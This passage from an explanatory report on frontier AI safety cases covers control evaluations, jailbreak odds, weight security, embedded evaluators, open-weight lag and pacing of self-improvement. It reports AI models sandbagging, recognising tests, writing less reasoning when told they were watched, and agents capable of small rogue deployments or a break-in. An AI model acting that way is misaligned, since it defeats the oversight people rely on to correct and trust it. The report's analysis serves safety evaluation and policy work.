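Researchers can also study a model's internals, its patterns of activity while it works. This matters because, as Barrett and colleagues explain, a safety case like DeepMind's makes a claim about what is inside the model, while tests only observe what it does. Internal activity can reveal that a model recognised a test without saying so, or behaved well for the wrong reason. But finding no sign of bad intent is reassuring only if the method would have detected it had it been there. Researchers can check this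 by planting a flaw in a model and asking others to find it, as Taylor and colleagues did in their sandbagging contest, where the testers mostly failed. Until testers do better in such contests, studying internals can warn of a problem or add some confidence, but it can't support a safety case on its own.

### Would the safeguards stop an attacker?

Developers test protections against misuse by paying specialists to defeat them. The results are easy to misread because a model that refuses most attempts can still be vulnerable to repeated ones. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have a 51 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, and an 83 per cent chance in 20.

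A developer can do much better by banning people who keep trying. If it catches and bans the attacker after half of all refusals, the chance of ever succeeding is

0.085 / (0.085 + 0.915 × 0.5) ≈ 0.16

With four separate accounts, however, the attacker is back to about 49 per cent. The safety case therefore depends on identity checks and how quickly staff act, as well as the model's refusals.

Some safeguard failures also matter more than others. Somebody planning a biological weapon would probably need many answers over several months, so a filter that fails occasionally may still prevent the attack. A hacker, however, may need only one piece of working code. Anthropic's policy partly reflects this difference, since it calls for a strong case that nobody can get around the safeguards "reliably" and "sustainably", which is a lower standard than perfection.

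Even a long trial can't rule out weaknesses. For example, Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards within days of its launch. But a trial does show roughly how much skill and time an attack takes, which is useful if the developer keeps testing after release and can fix the weaknesses people find.

Control evaluations apply the same idea to the model itself. Testers assume that the model is trying to defeat its developer's protections, and check whether it could succeed. Shlegeris compares this to a bank, which expects to hire a few dishonest tellers and so makes theft difficult for every teller. People, often with help from AI, play the part of the dishonest model. A great advantage of this method is that the developer does not have to prove that the model has good intentions. But the result holds only if the people are at least as good at defeating the protections as the model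 would be, and that becomes less likely as models improve.

### Can the developer keep the model from being stolen?

A thief who copies a model's parameters, or weights, can run the model without the filters, bans and monitors, so a developer whose safety case relies on these safeguards also has to show that theft is unlikely.

The research organisation RAND has proposed five security levels, from SL1, which should keep out amateurs, to SL5, which should withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. SL4 is meant to withstand those states' more routine operations. Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could help experts create new biological weapons or could automate the work of large research teams.

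RAND judged that SL5 is not yet possible. A developer whose model would be catastrophic if a leading state stole it therefore can't complete its safety case by pointing to its security. It would have to argue that no such state will seriously try to steal the model, or that the state would gain little from it. Otherwise, it would have to wait to build the model. Anthropic's policy relies partly on diplomacy, on the grounds that companies and countries bound by a credible safety agreement would not need to treat each other as potential thieves. In the meantime, the company plans "moonshot" research into security against the best-resourced attackers.

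Security tests have the same weakness as capability tests. A break-in proves that a vulnerability exists, but testers may fail to find one only because they lack the time or skill of a foreign intelligence service. A company may also not know that someone has already copied its model.

Employees are also a threat. Anthropic recommends that developers of the most capable models restrict what insiders can do with them, "up to and including the company's CEO". Few other parts of any developer's policy bear directly on the risk of a lasting seizure of power. A company can hardly certify these restrictions itself, since its chief executive might be able to overrule whoever checks them.

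### METR's report on four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, is the broadest outside check so far. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models and the models' unedited reasoning. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going. METR combined this with its own tests, public documents and a record of past incidents.

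METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but not a robust one, and this conclusion still rested partly on what the agents were unable to do. They could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks, as long as the results were easy to check, but they were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

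The companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on earlier arrangements. But a month later, METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol under the older kind of agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text (METR, 2026).

METR acknowledged that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the risk, set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies. It stands by its conclusions, and there is no sign that any company suppressed an important finding. But readers can't use the report to tell which company was most careful.

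### The promise of embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more permanent arrangement in which each leading company would take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company. The Indian Express reports that they would have desks, badges, company laptops and roughly the same permissions as internal risk teams. They would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Sam Altman soon promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access".

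Such evaluators could supply much of the information that Barrett and colleagues, who worked outside Google, lacked. The outside team couldn't find out who at Google would use Gemini or how anyone would oversee it, but an evaluator working inside the company could ask.

Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator on 18 September: Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. It also says that there are no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report. On the same day, more than 100 researchers signed a letter setting out minimum conditions for independence. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that, under these conditions, an evaluator should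 not be owned or governed by a leading AI company, have other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on its findings.

Accenture appears to fail the second condition. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture has run a joint business group with Anthropic since a partnership announced in December 2025. Faculty may do excellent technical work, but a harsh report could harm the business of Accenture, its parent company.

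METR has looked more deeply into Anthropic than any other outsider with published results. It worked there from 12 August to 29 October, starting a month before Amodei made his promise, and studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It saw internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. In its summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, METR says it could publish its conclusions freely despite Anthropic's redactions, and lists the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal.

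OpenAI announced pilot agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The terms below come from Transluce and from the company statements that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Main task | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
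| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Study model internals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These are serious organisations with useful tasks, but OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its six weeks of access are not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. thezvi adds that none of the four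 assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, the main purpose of the idea.

OpenAI replies that there are no standards for this work yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also lets assessors ask to speak to more staff. Transluce will publish which access requests OpenAI refused and will give its unredacted findings to the board's safety committee. Those terms are worth keeping, but the limit on internal-only models leaves a large gap, because an internal research model was mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face.

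### Evaluators who need to be invited back

The companies have some legitimate reasons for caution. An evaluator who moves between rivals could carry trade secrets from one to another, and every extra person with access gives hackers another target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, though the key worked only for public models.

To judge the risk, outsiders often need the information a company most wants to protect. Until early October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish, according to people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It now lets evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to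 redact confidential information.

Employees may also be reluctant to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and that two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, the firings give employees who notice a problem a reason to keep quiet about it.

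The investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows how investigators' dependence on a company for access can affect their report. OpenAI first offered METR and Redwood Research two days on site, which grew to six days over three trips. The investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last trip, after they had pointed out gaps. They praised the access they eventually got and stood by their findings, but said that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting evaluators after future incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

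Anthropic says evaluators' funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. That would remove one conflict of interest, but METR takes no money from AI companies and still made concessions because it needed their cooperation. Evaluators would also need a right of access that a company couldn't withdraw after an unwelcome report.

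## What must society have in place?

An outside evaluator with complete access to Anthropic and OpenAI still couldn't check other developers. Those developers reach the same abilities later, and some publish their models' parameters. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested one of these published models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 was a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, and refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in the test. Careful companies can delay the spread of a dangerous ability, but the outcome once it spreads depends on how well everyone else has prepared.

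### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers estimate the delay by finding how long ago a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's current score. The table combines figures from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

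| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight model | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General, best US model | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

The hacking estimates may already be out of date, because Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November. They may also slightly overstate the delay, since AISI made no special effort to draw out the open-weight models' full ability. AISI had measured a delay of 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025, so the delay seems to have shortened.

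All these figures count from the day a closed model became publicly available. As Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A developer that warns the public before release therefore adds to the time available. OpenAI's warning about Astra added 27 days.

### Using the delay to prepare

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can build defences against it. She thinks governments should plan around the delay instead of trying to make it permanent.

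Toner's reason is that a fixed level of ability gets cheaper to reproduce every year. A government can track who is training the most advanced models because that takes an enormous computing cluster, but it can't track every model able to help a novice hack a power grid if such a model will soon run on a good laptop. She compares this to a nuclear weapon that needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

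In this strategy, capability evaluations show that the preparation period has begun. Toner welcomes uplift trials for that reason. She also supports modest delays in releasing open-weight models, because the delays give defenders more time to prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise treats adaptation as a complement to restrictions on what models can do.

The strategy works only if defenders can finish before attackers get a comparable model. Two warnings in 2026 give some idea of how often defenders will finish in time.

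### What defenders did with Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, saying that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent its misuse. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain essential software, so they could find the flaws in their own software first. Epoch AI later combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend.

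The partners found flaws quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that they had found more than 10,000 serious ones by 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model, over ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and use. Volunteers maintain many of them. By the same date, the company had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

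The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), complained that almost nothing had been fixed and that Anthropic expected people to trust figures it would not explain. Anthropic had already responded to the complaint about fixes, pointing out that developers usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it and that most of that time had yet to pass. Schneier also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch's benchmarks don't settle this, since they mostly measure how well a model can exploit flaws rather than find them.

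By November it had passed, and still few of the findings had been fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings in open-source software and 217 fixes. Only 15 of those fixes came in the previous two months, while Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings.

The comparison is somewhat unfair, because nobody had checked most of the findings or told the maintainers about them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives a better denominator, the 5,276 entries in Anthropic's public ledger after subtracting duplicates and withdrawn reports. Maintainers had fixed about 4 per cent of these. The true share is probably higher, though no plausible correction would raise it above half. VulnCheck, a security company, found 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic,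 twice as many as the ledger's fixes, and the ledger leaves out what partners fixed in their own products.

Anthropic's staff could not keep up either. By October they had checked only about 6,000 of 29,000 candidate flaws, so the company began offering maintainers free reports straight from the model. Early results were mixed. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that specialists examined 97 serious findings and rejected only one as invalid, though 11 were duplicates. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, had analysed 34 reports by November and judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. Direct reports shift the work of checking from Anthropic's staff to maintainers, who were already short of time.

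Meanwhile, open-weight models were catching up. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). On that one test, Mythos Preview's head start had lasted about four months. GLM-5.3 was further behind on Epoch's broader measure.

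A patch can also help attackers until users install it, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Mozilla is one of the faster organisations at fixing its software.

VulnCheck argues that the danger was exaggerated, since attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws by November. That may be right, but attackers had only recently got models close to Mythos Preview, so the low count is weak evidence about what will happen in 2027.

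The head start helped organisations that owned their code and employed people to repair it. Companies using a public Claude model to scan their own software patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The head start did much less for software that depends on volunteers, although large companies use that software too. When Anthropic announced in June that it was expanding the programme, it promised to shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them. The November figures suggest that this was the right priority but that the shift had not gone nearly far enough.

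### The warning about cryptography

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had been testing unreleased models, partly to learn what the models could do and partly to give defenders time. Supporters of capability evaluations hope for this kind of warning, which came before any customer could use the models.

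An earlier sign came in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how Mythos Preview had helped the company's researchers find better attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

The US government received the new findings first. The companies say they reported the findings promptly, but they have not disclosed when they made them, so outsiders can't tell how much notice officials had. The public heard a few days before the companies' statement, when the National Security Agency warned of a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws*. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public and did not name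 the affected methods. Secrecy is sensible because naming the methods would tell attackers where to look. But it also means a hospital's technical staff know they have to replace something without knowing which of their systems is most exposed.

A replacement already exists in post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. It relies on different mathematics and does not share these weaknesses. The US standards agency, NIST, published its first post-quantum standards in August 2024. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green argued in July that AI could hardly have become good at code-breaking at a better time, because the move to the new methods was already under way. He made an exception for the case where AI undermines all the hard mathematical problems that cryptographers rely on. A warning would then be of little use, because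 there would be nothing to switch to.

Switching takes much longer than installing a patch, because organisations have to find every place they use the old methods and make sure other people's systems can handle the new ones. OpenAI and Anthropic had expected to need several years but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, which gives them up to seven months. They did not offer a timetable for anyone else. In 2022, the US government set 2035 as the goal for its own move.

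Suppose a model with this ability went on sale in January 2027 and open-weight models followed three to seven months later. Attackers could then gain the ability, without safeguards, sometime between April and August. Two rich companies that control their own systems might be ready by then, but most hospitals, local governments and small banks would not. If the weakness allows decryption, switching also can't protect messages that somebody has already intercepted and stored.

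The government and the companies may also disagree about whether to keep looking for weaknesses. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. In their statement, the companies argue that a slowdown would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. This argument is strong if adversaries are close to making them, but if they are years behind, each new finding mainly gives them something else to steal.

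### Defences for biology and infrastructure

Biological defences would take longer still. Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens, building factories that can quickly expand production, stockpiling protective equipment and improving disease monitoring. She stresses that she isn't an expert and offers this only as a sketch. Most of these measures would also help against natural outbreaks, so they would be useful even if nobody ever used AI to make a biological weapon.

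Progress has been uneven. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign dangerous proteins and found that DNA suppliers' screening software missed many of the new versions. After an update prompted by this finding, the software caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. But screening only protects people if suppliers do it. US screening rules introduced under President Biden applied to buyers with federal funding, and in May 2025 the Trump administration ordered officials to revise or replace them. In August 2025, the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, although mRNA is one of the fastest ways to make a vaccine against a new disease.

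Protecting critical infrastructure requires less new science. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that hospitals, water plants and similar organisations had only months to prepare for AI-assisted attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had given a similar warning in June. Uren thinks the agencies were right to assume that nobody could still prevent attackers from getting these abilities (*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, 2026).

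Most of the advice is old. Anthropic recommends stronger default settings, multi-step logins and detailed records of network activity, all of which help even when a patch arrives late. Toner adds plans for recovering from a large attack and training for the people who run essential services. Money and staff are harder to find than advice. Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026) mentions a new Anthropic programme for operators of power grids and water systems, but a small water company with nobody to install updates can't do much with a list of its security flaws.

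### Should resilience come before restrictions?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued that safety is not a property of a model, go further than Toner. They expect AI to change society over decades, because people and institutions adopt new technology slowly. They want governments to prioritize resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They are wary of policies that keep powerful models in a few hands, because these concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if the restrictions fail.

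*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes a related argument by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have taken an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. They have partly worked because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is difficult to get. A model's parameters, by contrast, are a file that anyone can copy.

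They are right that restrictions on a fixed ability will eventually fail, and the narrowing gap in hacking supports this. Their view also doesn't require anyone to predict which model will be dangerous. But slow adoption is only partly reassuring, because the inertia that keeps AI from transforming hospitals quickly also keeps hospitals from defending themselves quickly. An attacker can use a new model the day it comes out, while a hospital may need a year to approve a change to its computers.

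Resilience also works best against harms that start small. A bank can learn from the first frauds and block later ones, but the first engineered pandemic could be catastrophic. For harms like this, even a few months of restrictions are worthwhile if people use the time to prepare. Toner accepts that her strategy could fail if AI progresses very fast, particularly if several new threats arrive within a few years. She also doesn't expect the strategy to help much against AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

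MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think progress could well be that fast. They ask readers to imagine a century of discoveries arriving within a decade. At that speed, the 23 years between the bombing of Hiroshima and the signing of the Non-Proliferation Treaty would shrink to little more than two. AI might help people make decisions faster, but elections, court cases and negotiations would still take time. The paper concludes that some preparations can't wait until AI is advanced enough to help with them. Several of these preparations address problems that no test of a model's abilities would reveal.

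### Who would be able to say no?

One risk is the concentration of power, which becomes easier once AI can replace the officials and soldiers who might refuse an order. Possible protections include requiring several people to approve changes to a military system's goals, letting outsiders look for hidden loyalties in models that governments use, and making sure courts and legislatures have models as good as the executive's.

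Early access for defenders makes this problem somewhat worse. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic shared an exceptional hacking tool with about 50 organisations it had chosen. Under Executive Order 14409, the US government helps choose who gets such models first. Early access is probably still better than giving the models to everyone at once, but people without access have to trust those who have it. Published selection rules and a fixed end date would make it easier to trust them.

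People could also lose influence without anyone seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) observes that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work more cheaply, competition will push companies and governments to use it, and each will have less reason to care what people want. These losses of influence could reinforce one another, because companies that earned their money with AI could lobby for laws that suited them, and citizens who paid little tax and could no longer threaten to strike would find it harder to resist.

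If countries with large oil revenues are a good guide, institutions that protect people's influence need to be in place before AI produces most of the income. Some of these countries' governments depend little on taxes and pay little attention to their citizens. Norway is an exception, but it already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil. One objection is that people would still have votes and property, and many democracies treat pensioners well even though they produce little. But pensioners live among workers whose labour the state needs, and they have families who vote, so the oil countries are a closer comparison.

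Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track this kind of decline directly. Useful measures might include the share of national income that goes to workers, how much governments depend on taxing them, and how many important decisions a person can still overturn.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also say that decisions about how to treat AI systems may come sooner than people expect. Nobody knows whether such systems could have experiences that matter morally. Asking them doesn't help much, because developers can train a model to claim feelings or to deny them. Society could make a very large mistake in either direction. If some systems can suffer, companies might create billions of them and come to depend on their work, which would make the practice hard to end. If they can't, giving them votes or property would transfer power from people to software that its owner can copy a million times.

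For now, small, reversible steps make the most sense. Anthropic has let some Claude models end abusive conversations since August 2025, and it later promised to keep the parameters of its publicly released models rather than delete them. Neither step commits anyone to a view about whether the models have experiences. Political rights for AI systems would be much harder to take back, so a society that wants to be able to correct its mistakes should decide who has the authority to grant such rights before a company or government grants them on its own.

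## How much time is needed, and who could secure it?

Replacing the internet's cryptography, preparing vaccines and protecting people's influence over governments could all take years. AI companies may not allow that much time. Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. If safety work falls behind, either it has to speed up or companies have to develop new models more slowly.

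### Why recursive self-improvement is the main concern

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building their own successors with little or no human involvement. No company has achieved this, but AI already does a large share of the work. METR estimates that Anthropic's benchmark scores are rising about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. About 80 per cent of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Anthropic reports that Claude leads 26 per cent of its AI research work, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

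People worry about this because the process could speed itself up. If ability doubled in four months, and the better models then made each later doubling a fifth shorter than the one before, ten doublings would take about 18 months, instead of 40 at a constant pace. But if easy discoveries ran out and each doubling took 10 per cent longer than the last, ten would take more than five years. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. In the faster one, the lead time a test gives would shrink along with the doubling time.

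Fist and Khan add in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that people would oversee less of the research just as its results became more dangerous. They also worry about power, because the usual delay before release could put a company's private models much further ahead of everyone else's if progress sped up.

There are good reasons to doubt that a runaway process is near. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributes the company's faster progress in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Naam points out that the length of real research tasks that AI can reliably do at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than well-known forecasts had implied. Computing power could also be a bottleneck, since even brilliant AI researchers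 need chips to run experiments. In the simple model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth of computing power halves the growth of time horizons. But that model assumes that no runaway process occurs, so it can't be used to predict whether one will.

METR's finding is the best outside evidence, although it covers one company and Anthropic redacted much of the data behind it. The finding doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating, but a company that has already doubled its pace could plausibly double it again before anyone agrees how to respond.

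### The case for carrying on

Researchers learn how to control AI partly by studying models that are capable enough to misbehave in revealing ways. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time couldn't deceive people well or act as agents. Opponents of a pause now could similarly argue that if researchers stop at today's models, they may learn little about the problems of the next ones.

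AI can also do some of the safety work. Fist and Khan describe an experiment in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested ideas about an open problem in AI safety. Over five to seven days, the models achieved a 97 per cent improvement, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers. If results like these carry over to harder problems, safety research could speed up along with everything else.

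Pachocki accepts part of this case. He wants development to go as fast as confidence in safety allows, with stronger oversight and a coordinated slowdown when necessary, according to *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (Kumari, 2026).

But the same models also speed up work on capabilities, and companies may give that work far more computing power. Flawed or sabotaged safety research would also be hard to catch, and oversight has lately become more difficult. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that somebody was reading its chain of thought. Carrying on is a reasonable plan only if oversight methods improve faster than models outgrow them.

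### What Amodei and Altman propose

Amodei proposes pacing development, which means improving models more slowly without stopping. Faster progress and the break-in at Hugging Face persuaded him. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks even an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

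In September, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, then coordination among democracies, and then with authoritarian governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into five principles for a US law. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to outside tests and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and let a regulator block the training or use of models whose abilities exceeded what their safeguards could handle.

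The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. During that time, a company couldn't use a significantly more capable new model to improve the abilities of later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has begun experimenting with a 14-day version that exempts research on alignment, security and safety.

Anthropic also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company has moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to alignment and security and fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

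On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if people could no longer understand it. The limit would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026).

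OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. For each token in a test, take the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If *L* is the average of these logarithms with the sign reversed, then

perplexity = e^*L*

A perplexity of 2 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Exame reports that on a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, *L* was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, or perplexities of roughly 2.7 and 2.5. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear when *L* falls to about 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, but doesn't know what they will be.

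Perplexity is a convenient measure because it has no pass mark for a model to reach too early, but it has serious weaknesses as a legal limit. Training after pretraining can make a model far more capable without changing the perplexity measured earlier. Companies also use different test data, and outsiders can't check results on OpenAI's private code. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal also doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would verify it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

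### How much time would these measures gain?

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, has estimated the effects of delay with a computer model in which people, computing power and AI systems improve AI software, and the improved systems then speed up the research. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

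The figure is small because the delay affects only one part of the loop. Anthropic is starting a single large training run later, but its staff are still running experiments, improving their methods and using existing models to help. When the run starts, it can use whatever they have learned in the meantime. Two to three days is about 5 to 7 per cent of six weeks, so in the model nearly all the progress happens anyway. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer. The estimate also measures only time, not any improvement in security or alignment during those weeks.

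Waiting periods do more because they slow the loop in which researchers use each model to develop the next. Even so, as Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, a 60-day wait has a limited effect because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. The total delay is longer than 60 days because slower research also holds up the next model, which then has its own waiting period.

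A wait also sets researchers back more when progress is faster, because the old model they have to use is further behind the newest one. The newest model is about 1.4 times as capable as one from two months earlier if ability doubles every four months, and four times as capable if it doubles every month.

Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a more direct restriction in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would use no more than 15 per cent of their computing power for research that improves capabilities. In their illustrative example, a company starts with 64 per cent going to this research and 4 per cent to other research.

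| Measure | What it would postpone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all office work | 3.5 to 5 months |
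| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 15 per cent cap from January 2027 | A runaway acceleration of AI progress | About a year |

All these figures come from the AI Futures Project or from other people using its model, so they don't confirm one another. They could be badly wrong if AI speeds up research less than the model assumes. The comparison between measures is more reliable than any single figure, because it depends mainly on how much of the research each measure leaves unrestricted. On that comparison, Amodei's proposed wait would gain far less than the year or two he wants. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine a cap, which slows research immediately, with a wait, which has more effect later.

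### The case for a halt

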